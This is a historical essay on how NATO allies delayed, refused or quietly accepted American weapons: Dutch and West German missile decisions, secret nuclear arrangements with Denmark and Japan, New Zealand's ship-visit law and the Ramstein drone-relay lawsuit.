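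In return for accepting the cruise missiles, Lubbers announced that the Dutch armed forces would keep only two of their six wartime nuclear tasks. NATO was already phasing out two of the others. The Dutch themselves dropped the remaining two, including the use of nuclear depth charges by patrol aircraft. NATO's secretary general, Lord Carrington, wrote to the government about the cut, but Lubbers insisted that it was inseparable from the decision on the missiles.

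The Dutch parliament approved the deployment treaty with the United States in February 1986 by 79 votes to 70. By then the Dutch had no formal grounds left for refusing. In December 1987, President Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Netherlands was the only one of the five host countries that had not received any of the American missiles.

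### Deployment despite protest

In West Germany the missiles split the governing Social Democrats. More than four million people signed the Krefeld Appeal, a manifesto against deployment, and at times more than a million demonstrated. Schmidt's coalition broke down in the autumn of 1982, partly because so many in his party had turned against the dual-track decision. His Christian Democratic successor, Helmut Kohl, supported the decision without hesitation.

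On his first visit to Washington as chancellor, in November 1982, Kohl gave up the condition that had shaped the allocation of the missiles, telling Reagan that West Germany would deploy even if all the other Europeans pulled out. Geiger reports in *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option* that this surprised even experienced officials in the chancellor's office. Kohl's majority in parliament reaffirmed the deployment on 22 November 1983, during a 23-hour debate. The first Pershing II missiles arrived a few hours later, and the next day the Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva talks.

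Britain and Italy also accepted cruise missiles. The first reached Britain on 14 November 1983, though the Labour Party and a large peace movement opposed them. Italy's parliament approved deployment the same week, and its missiles went to Comiso in Sicily.

Parliamentary majorities explain more clearly than the size of the protests why West Germany, Britain and Italy accepted missiles on schedule and the Netherlands did not. Dutch opposition was larger in proportion to the population, but all the host countries had mass demonstrations. After elections in 1983, the first three countries had governments that supported the missiles and had the votes to deploy them. The Netherlands had no majority for an unequivocal yes until November 1985. Protest could delay the missiles where a government depended on a few doubtful members, but not where it had a secure majority.

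Kohl's loyalty brought him some influence. After protesters attacked his motorcade during a visit to West Germany in June 1983, Vice-President George H. W. Bush wrote to Reagan that Washington should keep to the schedule but do all it could to ease Kohl's problems. Bonn had been lobbying for a more flexible position in the Geneva talks, so that the West would not seem to be offering Moscow all or nothing. That year the United States proposed several interim solutions under which each side could have kept some missiles. Moscow accepted none, but the proposals helped Kohl to argue that the West had tried to reach an agreement.

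### Who produced the treaty of 1987?

The idea at the centre of the INF Treaty came largely from Europe. Under the "zero option", the Soviet Union would give up its SS-20s and similar missiles, and NATO would not deploy its own. A Dutch diplomat raised the possibility at a NATO meeting in November 1979, and some Social Democrats in the Netherlands and West Germany were considering similar ideas. Italy's parliament attached a similar condition to its approval of the dual-track decision that December.

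Schmidt and his foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, then lobbied for the zero option throughout 1981, because it gave them an answer to the peace movement. Reagan adopted it on 18 November. The evening before, Schmidt had told German television that the Americans had taken up the idea "after long talks with us". In the Pentagon, the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and his adviser Richard Perle also supported it, but because they expected Moscow to reject it. Many people in the German peace movement opposed it for the same reason. Geiger concludes that Schmidt's government and the American opponents of arms control together made the zero option the Western position.

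Moscow rejected the American proposal. The Soviet Union would have had to remove hundreds of missiles in return for an American promise not to deploy any, and its leaders hoped that protest would keep the American missiles out of Europe anyway. Talks resumed only in March 1985, the month Gorbachev came to power. He and Reagan came close to an agreement at Reykjavik in October 1986. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped his demand that an agreement also cover Reagan's missile defence programme, and in April he proposed also eliminating shorter-range missiles, with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres.

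Several host governments were now uneasy about removing all the missiles, which they had once requested. Thatcher was alarmed by the prospect. Kohl told Reagan after Reykjavik that removal would increase the advantage the Soviet Union had from its larger armies and weaken the American commitment to Europe. He accepted it a few months later, partly to avoid isolation in NATO. The Belgian and Dutch governments were more enthusiastic. In November 1986 Lubbers urged Gorbachev to stop linking the missiles to missile defence, though there is no evidence that this influenced Gorbachev's decision to do so three months later.

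The last obstacle to the treaty was West Germany's 72 ageing Pershing IA missiles, for which the United States held the nuclear warheads. Kohl wanted to keep them out of the treaty, and Moscow insisted on including them. On 26 August 1987 Kohl agreed to scrap them once the superpowers had carried out the agreement. Gassert argues in *West German Politics, the INF Treaty, and the Popular Dynamics of Peace* that Kohl seemed to be yielding to foreign pressure but was mostly responding to voters and to his own coalition. In September 1983, 53 per cent of West Germans told pollsters they felt threatened by the East. Four years later, 63 per cent saw no such threat. Kohl's party had lost votes in state elections in spring 1987, and his liberal coalition partners were ready to give the missiles up.

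Historians disagree about how much credit protest deserves for the INF Treaty. According to Gassert, Lawrence Wittner sees the treaty as a late victory for the peace movement, while Jeffrey Herf attributes the change in public opinion to Gorbachev. Gassert thinks the movement failed to stop the deployment in 1983 but made voters readier for disarmament once relations with Moscow improved. In a 2024 lecture on the missiles, the historian Susan Colbourn concluded that NATO's leaders clearly took public opinion into account (Quick, 2024, *Susan Colbourn (Duke University) Gives Brown Bag Lecture on Euromissiles, NATO*).

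The opposing view is that deployment deserves the credit. Kieninger, a historian of the period's diplomacy, says the dual-track decision rested on the premise that lasting arms control had to begin with a build-up. The sequence of events partly supports this view. Moscow refused the zero option in 1981, when NATO had no missiles to remove, and accepted it after NATO had deployed hundreds. But deployment at first ended the talks. The missiles kept arriving throughout 1984, and the Soviet Union responded by deploying more of its own. It accepted terms it had called unreasonable only after its leadership changed.

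The evidence that allied pressure mattered is therefore strongest for the treaty's terms. Without the need to satisfy European parliaments, a Reagan administration full of sceptics would have had little reason in 1981 to propose removing every missile. After Reagan proposed this publicly, the West could hardly refuse when Gorbachev accepted. The evidence that allies or protesters caused Gorbachev to accept is much weaker, and in the final year the largest host governments were slowing the agreement down.

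### Replacing the Lance missile

The treaty left West Germany with short-range nuclear missiles such as the Lance, which its people had most reason to fear. A popular saying of the time was "the shorter the missiles, the deader the Germans". The Lance had a range of about 120 kilometres, so one fired from West Germany would hit East Germany or, if an invasion had already crossed the border, West Germany itself.

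NATO's Nuclear Planning Group agreed in Montebello, Canada, in 1983 to modernise the alliance's short-range nuclear weapons. The planned successor to Lance would have had a range of about 450 kilometres, just below the limit that the INF Treaty later set. *Will NATO settle for Kohl cuts*, an article on the dispute, counted 88 Lance launchers and 600 to 800 missiles in Europe. Most of them were in West Germany.

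American officials thought that the missile's longer range would meet some German objections, according to Larsen (1991), *The Politics of NATO Short-Range Nuclear Modernization 1983-1990*, a doctoral study based on interviews with participants. Launchers could stand further from the border, giving leaders more time to decide whether to fire. The missile could also reach targets in Eastern Europe beyond East Germany, so Germans would not be its only possible victims. But it would still have been based mainly in West Germany and could still have struck East Germany.

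Bonn was afraid of being singled out, as it had been over the neutron warhead. In a letter from a file that the Reagan Library (2023) released, the writer admitted that Americans had "only recently" begun to appreciate how deep this fear was, and proposed giving the new missile a range of about 500 kilometres and only conventional warheads. The Pentagon kept working on a nuclear version.

Bonn again asked for time. Kohl faced an election in December 1990, and his party had just lost ground in West Berlin, Frankfurt and the state of Hesse. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Baker Fails to Budge Kohl on NATO Missiles*, James Baker, the American secretary of state, visited him early in 1989 to seek a decision at NATO's next summit, but left without one. That spring Kohl told parliament that NATO would not decide until 1992. His government also asked for early talks with Moscow on short-range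 missiles. The Americans and the British feared these talks would end in a third "zero" and leave NATO with no nuclear missiles on the continent.

Washington refused the request for early talks, and some Americans wanted it to go further. The conservative Heritage Foundation's paper *Rebuffing Bonn's Unilateral Attempt to Torpedo NATO Policy* urged Bush, now president, to state publicly that he could not justify keeping American troops in West Germany if Bonn moved on its own towards ridding the country of nuclear weapons. This was a threat to abandon a government that was trying to reduce the risk of entrapment.

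The allies compromised at their Brussels summit on 29 and 30 May 1989. The George H.W. Bush Library has the transcript of the news conference at which Bush explained the terms:

- NATO would not decide on the new missile until 1992, but the allies recognised the value of continued American research on it.
- The United States would be ready to negotiate with Moscow on short-range missiles, but no reductions would take place until both sides had carried out an agreement on conventional forces.
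- The talks would aim only at partial reductions, so some missiles would remain. "Partial means partial," Bush said.

Kohl had obtained his delay and the prospect of talks. In return he had dropped his demand for early negotiations and accepted that the talks would not abolish the missiles. Genscher, who had wanted to go further than Kohl, told parliament that nuclear weapons were indispensable for the time being. But on 13 June Kohl and Gorbachev, who was visiting Bonn, discussed Kohl's opposition to deploying the American missiles, according to World History Commons.

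### German objections and the end of the Warsaw Pact

The Berlin Wall opened in November 1989, and communist governments fell across Eastern Europe over the following weeks. On 3 May 1990 Bush cancelled the Lance replacement and the modernisation of American nuclear artillery shells in Europe. In his statement, which the American Presidency Project reproduces, he said that with democracy coming to Eastern Europe and Soviet troops going home, "there is less need for nuclear systems of the shortest range".

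German objections caused the delay. NATO postponed the missile at Bonn's urging in May 1989, when the Berlin Wall was still standing and the Warsaw Pact was still NATO's military opponent. But the Soviet threat already seemed to be shrinking. Gorbachev had announced large cuts in his forces in December 1988, and the New York Review of Books reported that his speech strengthened West German opposition to modernisation. Genscher could now argue that the new missile hardly mattered.

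The cancellation is harder to attribute. Larsen argues that the changes in Eastern Europe only accelerated a trend that would probably have ended the programme eventually. He points to German and Belgian opposition, tight budgets, the US Army's mixed feelings about the missile and resistance in Congress. AP's *President calls for NATO summit* (1990) reported that Congress had balked at Bush's request for 112 million dollars for modernisation because it doubted that NATO would ever install the missiles. German resistance thus made the missile harder to fund in Washington. Carter had faced a similar difficulty with the neutron warhead.

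Larsen's argument is plausible, but nobody can know what NATO would have decided in 1992 if the Warsaw Pact had survived. In May 1989 all the allies, including West Germany, agreed that they would need ground-based nuclear missiles for the foreseeable future. Kohl had accepted unpopular missiles before and might have done so again after winning an election. German objections delayed a decision on the programme until events in the East overtook it, and those events best explain why Bush cancelled it in 1990 instead of waiting until 1992.

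### Delay as a way of refusing

The Dutch and West German governments each kept a weapon out of their countries by asking for more time. Neither rejected NATO's plans in principle, so their allies had no clear refusal to punish and could still hope for agreement. The delay also helped politically at home, where Van Agt kept his coalition together and Kohl moved the decision past an election.

The two delays had very different effects on the weapons programmes. The Dutch share was 48 of the 572 missiles, and the United States could deploy the rest while it waited. It worried less about losing those 48 than about other hosts following the Dutch example. But most of the Lance replacements would go to West Germany, so the West German delay left the United States without a reason to build them.

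Time also favoured West Germany because the old missiles were wearing out. Before the 1989 summit, the defence analyst Hans Binnendijk warned in *NATO's nuclear modernization dilemma* that NATO would need to replace Lance by the mid-1990s or face "functional unilateral disarmament" of its short-range missiles. A government that opposed modernisation could therefore get much of what it wanted by putting off a decision. The Dutch lacked this advantage because they had no cruise missiles to wear out. After the parliamentary vote of February 1986, only a change of policy or a superpower agreement could have stopped the new missiles from arriving in 1988.

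The Dutch were also able to wait because other hosts had not. If all five hosts had postponed their missiles, the United States would have had none in Europe to trade for the SS-20s, and Moscow would have had less reason to negotiate. Other hosts resented the difference. *Netherlands criticised over nuclear reduction* (The Press, 1985) reports that after the Dutch announced in November 1985 that they would cut their nuclear tasks, Italy's defence minister, Giovanni Spadolini, called the decision "highly inappropriate". He pointed out that Italy had taken its cruise missiles and kept its nuclear tasks despite having the largest communist party in the West. Weinberger warned that other countries would have to take over the tasks the Dutch were giving up.

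## Weapons the host could not see: Greenland, Japan and New Zealand

The governments that argued over cruise missiles and the Lance knew which weapons the United States wanted to put on their soil, but a government that admits a foreign warship or bomber may not know what weapons it is carrying. A nuclear depth charge in a ship's magazine is not visible from the quay, and under international law the host's officials cannot board a warship without its captain's permission. Software would be even harder to inspect. Denmark, Japan and New Zealand, all American allies, banned nuclear weapons from their territory, but the United States would not say publicly whether its ships and aircraft complied.

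### How "neither confirm nor deny" works

American officials do not say whether a given ship, aircraft or base has nuclear weapons. In *Hudson River Sloop Clearwater v. DEPT. OF NAVY* (1987), a federal court quoted the US Navy's reasons from documents about a planned base in New York harbour. An enemy who knew where the weapons were could count them and work out how the navy meant to use them, and a saboteur would know which ships were worth attacking.

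The policy works only if officials apply it to every ship, including those without nuclear weapons. If a captain denied having nuclear weapons in one port and declined to comment in the next, his silence would amount to a confirmation. The navy therefore kept the rule after it had taken the weapons off its ships. The Federation of American Scientists' *Navy Personnel Ordered Not To Discuss Public Nuclear Policy* (Aftergood 2006) describes a new instruction that forbade personnel to reveal whether any specific ship carried nuclear weapons, or even to pass on rumours. Yet the same instruction stated that American policy was not to deploy nuclear weapons on these ships.

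The navy's reasons for the policy concerned enemies, but it also affected allies. Hans Kristensen, who has studied its history, argues that host governments that accepted the policy had to accept that nuclear weapons would occasionally enter their countries, and that those that could not admit this publicly decided to "turn a blind eye". The Federation of American Scientists' *Declassified*, an article on Pentagon figures released long afterwards, says that American vessels from aircraft carriers to supply ships carried nuclear weapons on port visits and routinely broke host countries' bans on them.

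### Greenland: the prime minister's secret note

Greenland is a Danish territory, and the United States had bases there under a 1951 defence agreement. The agreement allowed the Americans to store supplies and bring in materials without inspection, but did not mention nuclear weapons. Washington believed the agreement already entitled it to store them at Thule, its air base in the far north-west. *No nuclear arms on Danish soil*, by the peace campaigners at fred.dk, quotes an internal American assessment from 1957 which suggested that the Danish government might "rather not know officially".

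The American ambassador, Val Peterson, thought he was morally obliged to be frank. On 13 November 1957 he asked the Danish prime minister, H. C. Hansen, whether Denmark wished to know before any nuclear weapons arrived in Greenland, but he did not ask for permission to deploy them.

Hansen answered in a note of a few sentences, which danmarkshistorien.dk reproduces in *H.C. Hansen-notatet til USA's ambassadør Val Peterson, 16. november 1957*. He wrote that Peterson had submitted no concrete plan for storing "munition of a special kind" and had not asked about Denmark's attitude. He did not think the ambassador's remarks "give rise to any comments from my side". Hansen told neither the rest of his government nor parliament's foreign policy committee about the exchange. A month later, at the Paris summit, he publicly refused American warheads.

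According to the State Department's *Informal Record of Remarks*, Hansen described the note as personal and highly secret, and limited it to one copy for each side. When American officials needed their copy in January 1968, they could not find it.

Danes later disagreed about whether the note amounted to consent. The historian Bo Lidegaard, in The Arctic Journal's *The air base*, considers it a silent acceptance and thinks the Americans were right to read it that way. Gert Petersen, a left-wing member of parliament, argued in a 1995 debate recorded in Folketingstidende that Hansen had only put the matter off until there was a plan to discuss. The wording allows Petersen's interpretation, but Peterson had offered to tell Hansen before the weapons came, and Hansen did not take up the offer.

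The weapons arrived three months later. Kristensen's *Secrecy On A Sliding Scale* lists four nuclear bombs and 15 bombs without their nuclear cores at Thule in 1958, and 48 warheads for anti-aircraft missiles from December 1959 to the summer of 1965. From 1961, B-52 bombers carrying nuclear bombs also crossed Greenland at least twice a day. They belonged to a force the United States kept in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy it on the ground. One bomber at a time circled above Thule to watch over the radar that would detect Soviet missiles.

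The Danish government knew that B-52s often flew over Greenland, but the United States did not tell it that the planes were carrying nuclear bombs. Some Danish officials evidently suspected it. Early in 1964, after a nuclear-armed B-52 had crashed in Maryland, the senior Danish official for Greenland and the American ambassador discussed what Denmark might say if the same thing happened near Thule.

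### The crash near Thule

On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out on the B-52 that was monitoring the radar, and its crew bailed out. Six of the seven survived. The aircraft crashed on the sea ice about 12 kilometres from Thule. The conventional explosives in its four hydrogen bombs went off and scattered radioactive debris, but there was no nuclear explosion.

Denmark was to hold an election two days later. Within hours of the American announcement, the foreign minister said that there were no nuclear weapons in Greenland and that he assumed no aircraft carried them over it, according to the Office of the Historian. The prime minister, Jens Otto Krag, made a similar statement. The American embassy urged Washington to stress that the bomber had "diverted" to Thule in an emergency, and both governments kept to this account, which omitted that the bomber had been circling over the base before the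 fire.

The Americans privately reminded the Danish ambassador of Hansen's note. Denmark then asked for an absolute ban on storing nuclear weapons in Greenland or flying them over it, and for American support for a public statement saying so. In its *Talking Points* (1968), the State Department judged that the United States had to give some formal assurance to keep its existing defence capability in Greenland, so the base and its radar gave Denmark bargaining power it had not used before.

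The United States and Denmark exchanged secret notes on 31 May 1968. *Note From the Danish Ambassador (Ronne) to Secretary of State Rusk* records Denmark's acceptance of an American promise not to store nuclear weapons in Greenland or fly them over it without Danish consent. Denmark could now veto what the United States had claimed as a right. However, *Briefing Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for European Affairs (Leddy)* reports that the United States had warned Denmark it might fly nuclear weapons over Greenland in a grave and sudden emergency that left no time to consult. The Danish foreign ministry had formally noted the warning.

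In its public statement that day, Denmark said only that nuclear weapons could not enter Greenland or its airspace, and that international law now guaranteed this. It did not mention the emergency exception or the possibility that a Danish government might consent.

Danish pressure produced the new promise but did not end the flights. The American air force had taken the bombs off its airborne bombers the day after the crash, before Denmark asked for anything. The United States had removed the warheads from Thule in 1965 because the US Army was closing its air defences there.

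Most Danes learned of Hansen's note only in 1995. American records released two years earlier had revealed the flights, and former workers at Thule who blamed the crash for their illnesses were demanding answers. In June the government told parliament about the note and the flights, and said the United States had acted in good faith. The foreign minister, Niels Helveg Petersen, then assured the press that no nuclear weapons had ever been on the ground, but within days the United States informed him by letter that they had.

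The government commissioned an inquiry, which concluded that Danish governments had run a "double nuclear policy" in the 1960s, publicly prohibiting nuclear weapons in Greenland while secretly accepting them. The inquiry's mandate covered only the years up to 1968 and excluded visits by warships. Krag had announced in 1963 that the ban applied to Danish ports and waters and that the allies were naturally aware of this, but his government did not ask them what their ships carried.

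### Japan: when is a weapon "introduced"?

Prime Minister Eisaku Sato told the Japanese parliament in December 1967 that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or permit their introduction. Parliament endorsed these three non-nuclear principles in a 1971 resolution but never made them law.

On paper, Japan already had a way to enforce its ban on introducing nuclear weapons. Japanese governments told parliament that the 1960 notes required Washington to consult Japan before bringing in such weapons. Since Washington had never asked for a consultation, they argued, no nuclear weapons had come in.

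The United States understood the arrangement differently. When the two governments negotiated the notes, Foreign Minister Aiichiro Fujiyama and the American ambassador, Douglas MacArthur II, also signed a confidential "Record of Discussion", which stated that prior consultation would not affect existing procedures for the entry of American ships and aircraft. American officials took this to mean that they could bring nuclear weapons into Japanese ports without asking, as long as they did not unload them. They considered a weapon introduced only if it was placed on Japanese land.

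According to The Japan Times' *Secret pacts existed; denials 'dishonest'*, the next American ambassador, Edwin Reischauer, reportedly confirmed this understanding with Foreign Minister Masayoshi Ohira in April 1963. The Japanese government neither protested nor changed its public position. The Nautilus Institute's *Japan Under the US Nuclear Umbrella* argues from declassified American documents that the United States routinely brought nuclear weapons into Japan during the Cold War.

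The United States governed Okinawa until 1972 and kept nuclear weapons there. President Richard Nixon agreed to remove them before returning the island to Japan, but in November 1969 he and Prime Minister Eisaku Sato signed a secret minute allowing their return in a great emergency. The United States would consult Japan first, and Sato promised that the answer would be yes. The consultation would have looked like a safeguard to the public, but it would have given Japan no chance to refuse.

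Japanese governments denied all this for decades, even after declassified American documents revealed much of it. In 2009 the Democratic Party of Japan came to power, and its foreign minister, Katsuya Okada, ordered an investigation. A panel of six experts under the political scientist Shinichi Kitaoka reported in March 2010. The panel distinguished secret pacts in a narrow sense, which rested on a formal agreement, from those in a broad sense, which were tacit (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). It placed the port visits in the broad category. It found no explicit agreement to exempt them from consultation, but concluded that Tokyo had knowingly let American ships enter without consultation.

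The Japanese Communist Party, which had published the "Record of Discussion" in 2000, thought this too lenient. *JCP chair issues statement on govt report regarding Japan-U.S. secret pacts* (2010) criticised the panel for acknowledging the document but failing to recognise it as a secret agreement. The party had a point, because two governments had signed the document and hidden it. But the panel also had reason to be cautious, since the clause never mentions nuclear weapons and the two governments seem at first to have understood it differently.

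Reports also differed on the Okinawa minute. WBUR's *Japan Confirms Secret Nuclear Pacts With U.S* counted it among the agreements that the panel had confirmed. The panel accepted that Sato and Nixon had signed the minute but hesitated to call it a secret pact, because Sato had kept his copy at home and apparently never told his successors about it. Other documents were missing, and Kyodo News' *Panel confirms Japan-U.S. secret pacts, leads to gov’t policy shift* (2010) mentions a media report that someone in the foreign ministry had ordered the disposal of some of them.

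The findings changed little in practice, because American surface ships had stopped carrying nuclear weapons almost 20 years before. Prime Minister Yukio Hatoyama kept the three principles. But Okada told parliament that a future government might face an emergency in which it could not protect Japan without letting in a nuclear-armed American ship. He said that government would have to decide, even at the risk of its political survival, and explain its decision to the public.

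In 2026 Sanae Takaichi's government wanted to put Okada's answer into written policy. *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (Jiji Press, 2026) reported that the government was considering keeping the three principles but adding an emergency exception to the security documents it planned to revise by the end of the year. Takaichi had long wanted to loosen the ban on bringing nuclear weapons into Japan. In June her coalition partner, the Japan Innovation Party, called for a "realistic review" of the ban.

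The question is becoming practical again because the United States is developing a nuclear cruise missile for its navy. *Japan PM's Office pressed JIP to go further in calling for review* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua based on the Japanese newspaper Mainichi Shimbun, says the missile is expected after 2032 and that submarines carrying it could call at Yokosuka, the American naval base near Tokyo. In *Neither Confirm nor Deny*, Larsen and Wirtz (2025) ask whether the navy should change what it says about nuclear weapons once such missiles are back at sea.

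Kommersant's *Беспринципная политика* (2026), a Russian newspaper article, reported in early December that the revision was still pending and that most Japanese supported the existing bans. A written exception would be more honest than the Cold War arrangement, since voters would know that their government might consent. But it would also make refusing harder in a crisis, because Washington could cite it.

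### New Zealand turns away the Buchanan

New Zealand's Labour Party won the July 1984 election on a promise to keep out nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships. The country was allied with Australia and the United States under the 1951 ANZUS treaty, and the United States had for years sent warships to its ports without disclosing what they carried. The new prime minister, David Lange, wanted to keep the promise and stay in the alliance.

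The two sides looked for a ship that could visit without causing a confrontation over nuclear weapons. Washington proposed the USS *Buchanan*, an ageing destroyer that ran on oil and probably had no nuclear weapons aboard. But it could fire nuclear depth charges, and the Americans would not say whether it had any. In early February 1985 Lange's government turned it down and offered to accept a frigate of a class that could not carry nuclear weapons instead.

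Washington refused the offer. Sending New Zealand only ships that obviously had no nuclear weapons would help it sort the fleet into nuclear-armed ships and the rest. Other hosts could then ask for the same treatment, and an enemy could use the list. The dispute over the *Buchanan* was therefore more about who could judge which American ships carried nuclear weapons than about any weapon aboard.

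The United States withdrew from joint exercises and cut the flow of intelligence to New Zealand. In August 1986, after talks with Australia in San Francisco, Secretary of State George Shultz announced that the United States was suspending its security obligations to New Zealand under ANZUS.

### The 1987 test for visiting ships

New Zealand's parliament put the ban into law in June 1987, in the New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament, and Arms Control Act. The Act makes the prime minister decide whether a ship is nuclear-armed, and does not require the ship's owner to declare anything. A request for a visit goes through these steps:

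1. The foreign government asks for permission for a warship to enter New Zealand's internal waters, which include its ports.
2. Officials establish how the ship is powered. If it uses nuclear power, the Act forbids the visit and the prime minister has no discretion.
3. For any other ship, officials gather what they can without asking the owner about its weapons. They can consider what the class of ship is able to carry, what the owner has said publicly about its fleet and what New Zealand's own intelligence suggests.
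4. The prime minister weighs this information and advice, including advice on the country's strategic and security interests.
5. The prime minister may approve the visit only if satisfied that the ship will not be carrying a nuclear explosive device when it enters. If doubt remains, the answer must be no.

The Act thus reverses the effect of American silence. Ships could enter Denmark and Japan as long as nobody proved that they carried nuclear weapons, whereas New Zealand keeps a ship out unless the prime minister is satisfied that it carries none. The prime minister could still admit a nuclear-armed ship by mistake, since nobody goes aboard to check. But an elected politician has to answer for the judgement, which no Danish or Japanese minister had to do.

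The Act still allows ships their right of passage through New Zealand's territorial sea, and it lets the prime minister approve whole categories of military aircraft, such as those supporting research in Antarctica. American military transports could therefore keep using Christchurch as their base for Antarctic flights throughout the dispute.

### From 1991 to the visit of 2016

The test became much easier to pass after September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush ordered tactical nuclear weapons off American surface ships and attack submarines. The navy finished removing them in 1992. A New Zealand prime minister could then rely on a published American policy that covered the whole surface fleet, instead of asking about individual ships.

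New Zealand deserves little credit for the removal. Bush acted as the Soviet Union was breaking up, and the navy was already retiring such weapons. In a December 1989 newspaper report in Papers Past, the Greenpeace researcher Joshua Handler said the navy no longer saw much value in them. The share of American surface combatants able to deliver nuclear weapons had fallen from 75 to 21 per cent in two years. Port disputes may also have influenced the navy, but Handler did not mention them.

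American warships still stayed away for another 25 years. The Federation of American Scientists identified two obstacles. One was the navy's continued policy of "neither confirm nor deny". The other was its "one-fleet" policy of sending no ships to a place that barred some of them, as New Zealand still barred those with nuclear power. When Washington eased its restrictions on military contacts in 2012, New Zealand's defence minister insisted that the ban would not change.

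In November 2016 the destroyer USS *Sampson* visited New Zealand for the 75th anniversary of the country's navy. Prime Minister John Key had approved the visit under the 1987 Act without any declaration from Washington about the ship. New Zealand had kept its law and the United States had kept its policy of silence, but the United States no longer refused to send ships.

The planned nuclear cruise missile may be less of a problem for New Zealand than for Japan. All American submarines are nuclear-powered, so if the navy puts the missile only on submarines, the Act will bar them regardless of what they carry. If surface ships also carry it, a prime minister will again have to judge each ship individually.

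### What the refusal cost, and whether it deterred others

New Zealand's forces could no longer train with the Americans, its officers lost places on American courses, and its ministers found it harder to see senior officials in Washington. But the United States imposed no trade sanctions. Australia remained allied with both countries and became New Zealand's main military partner.

New Zealand could bear the American punishment because it was remote and faced no obvious threat of invasion. Even the opposition National Party, which had wanted to repair the alliance, accepted the ban before it won the 1990 election. The United States had no major combat base in New Zealand, and its ships could use Australian ports instead, so the ban hardly hampered American operations and the United States could punish New Zealand with little harm to itself.

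Japan and Denmark had more to lose than New Zealand from a quarrel with the United States. Both lay close to the Soviet Union and relied on American protection. Japan also hosted bases that the United States could not easily have replaced, which gave Tokyo a strong bargaining position but made a quarrel riskier for both sides. The two governments preserved their alliances with the United States by not asking whether visiting ships carried banned weapons, which left American commanders to decide how far the bans applied to those ships.

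The punishment of New Zealand cannot explain their choice, because both had made it long before 1985. The punishment may have discouraged them from changing their minds. Washington worried about imitators, although Lange repeatedly said that his policy was not for export.

Denmark came closest to imitating New Zealand. On 14 April 1988 parliament passed a Social Democratic resolution requiring the government to tell visiting warships that they must not bring nuclear weapons into Danish ports. It did not require captains to reveal anything, and Nukestrat's *The 1988 National Election* argues that a statement the next day by George Shultz, the US secretary of state, shows he understood this. The centre-right government nevertheless treated the resolution as a threat to Denmark's place in NATO and called an election. The American ambassador, Terence Todman, advised Washington to stress that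 countries that failed to meet their obligations risked "losing the benefits".

After the election, the Social Liberals, who had backed the resolution, joined the government. The government sent its allies a general letter about Danish policy instead of notifying each ship. About half a year later, the American destroyer *Dahlgren* visited Aarhus. Gert Petersen told parliament in 1995 that researchers had since examined the ship's logbooks and found that it had almost certainly been carrying nuclear weapons.

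The Danish episode is the best evidence that the threat of punishment worked, though it is not conclusive. Danish ministers feared for their standing in NATO, and Washington had shown in New Zealand that it would suspend a commitment over port visits. But the governing parties had opposed the resolution anyway, and the election also gave them a chance to end years of parliamentary defeats on security policy. No other American ally adopted New Zealand's test for ships.

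## Armed drones and the data relay at Ramstein

Germany provides the site for a satellite station at Ramstein, an American air base in the south-west of the country. The station relays data between armed American drones bound for Yemen and their pilots in the United States. The drones typically take off from Djibouti in East Africa and never enter Germany. In this they differ from the nuclear weapons that Danish and Japanese governments preferred not to ask about, which entered those countries' ports or airspace.

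A Yemeni family, not the German government, objected to this arrangement. The family sued Germany in 2014 after an American drone killed two of their relatives. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled against them in 2025, but it used their case to define when Germany must act against an ally's use of a base on German soil.

### How the relay works

The law professor Stefan Talmon (2021), in *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use*, summarises the chain as the family described it in court. A command reaches the drone, and the result reaches the pilot, in five steps:

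1. A pilot in the United States moves the controls, and a computer turns the movement into data.
2. A fibre-optic cable carries the data across the Atlantic to Ramstein.
3. The relay station at Ramstein transmits the data to a satellite, which passes them on to the drone over Yemen.
4. The drone turns, points its camera or fires a missile.
5. The drone's video and instrument readings return by the same route, through the satellite, Ramstein and the cable, and the pilot decides what to do next.

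The chain needs a relay because the earth is curved. Signals travel in straight lines, so a satellite can link two places directly only if it is above the horizon in both. A communications satellite that stays over one spot orbits about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, and from that height it can link places no more than about 162 degrees of longitude apart. Nevada, where many drone pilots work, and eastern Yemen are about 164 degrees apart. A second satellite could bridge the gap, but each trip up and down takes about a quarter of a second, and a cable to Germany is much faster.

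The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), a Berlin organisation that supported the family, maintains that the United States could not control its drones over Yemen in real time without the data that pass through Ramstein. ECCHR's *No responsibility, no consequences* (2025) adds that the base has the largest US centre abroad for distributing and analysing such data. But a relay station can operate anywhere with a good cable connection and a line of sight to the right satellite. *For 13 years 4 German governments have turned a blind eye* (2026), an article critical of the German government, describes the American base at Sigonella in Sicily as comparably equipped. A German ban might therefore have interrupted the flights only until the United States rerouted the data through another host country.

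Germany had its best chance to refuse the Ramstein relay station before it was built. American forces told the defence ministry about the plan in April 2010 and again in November 2011, and explained that the station would also help to control armed drones abroad. In December 2011 the ministry replied that it had no objections.

### The lawsuit, 2014–2020

On 29 August 2012, missiles from an American drone killed five people in Khashamer, a village in eastern Yemen. The dead were an imam, Salem bin Ali Jaber; his nephew Waleed, a policeman; and three suspected members of al-Qaeda. Salem had preached against al-Qaeda days earlier, according to ECCHR's *Ramstein before the constitutional court* (2021). Almost nine years after the strike, the United States had still not formally acknowledged it.

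In October 2014, three relatives who still lived in Yemen and feared another attack there sued Germany in the administrative court in Cologne. They wanted the German government to forbid the United States to use Ramstein for lethal strikes in Yemen. American federal courts gave potential victims no protection, as Giegerich explains in *Can German Courts Effectively Enforce International Legal Limits on US Drone Strikes*.

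The family based their claim on the right to life and physical integrity in the German constitution. German courts have long held that this right requires the state to protect people from others as well as not harm them itself. The family argued that this duty also covered foreigners abroad who were endangered by a third state, because part of the equipment was in Germany.

The Cologne court dismissed the case on 27 May 2015. It considered only whether the government's view of the strikes' legality was reasonable, and did not rule on whether they were lawful. The government had found no sign of a violation, and the court accepted this because Yemen was in an internal armed conflict, al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch appeared organised enough to be a party to it, and the United States was acting in agreement with the Yemeni government.

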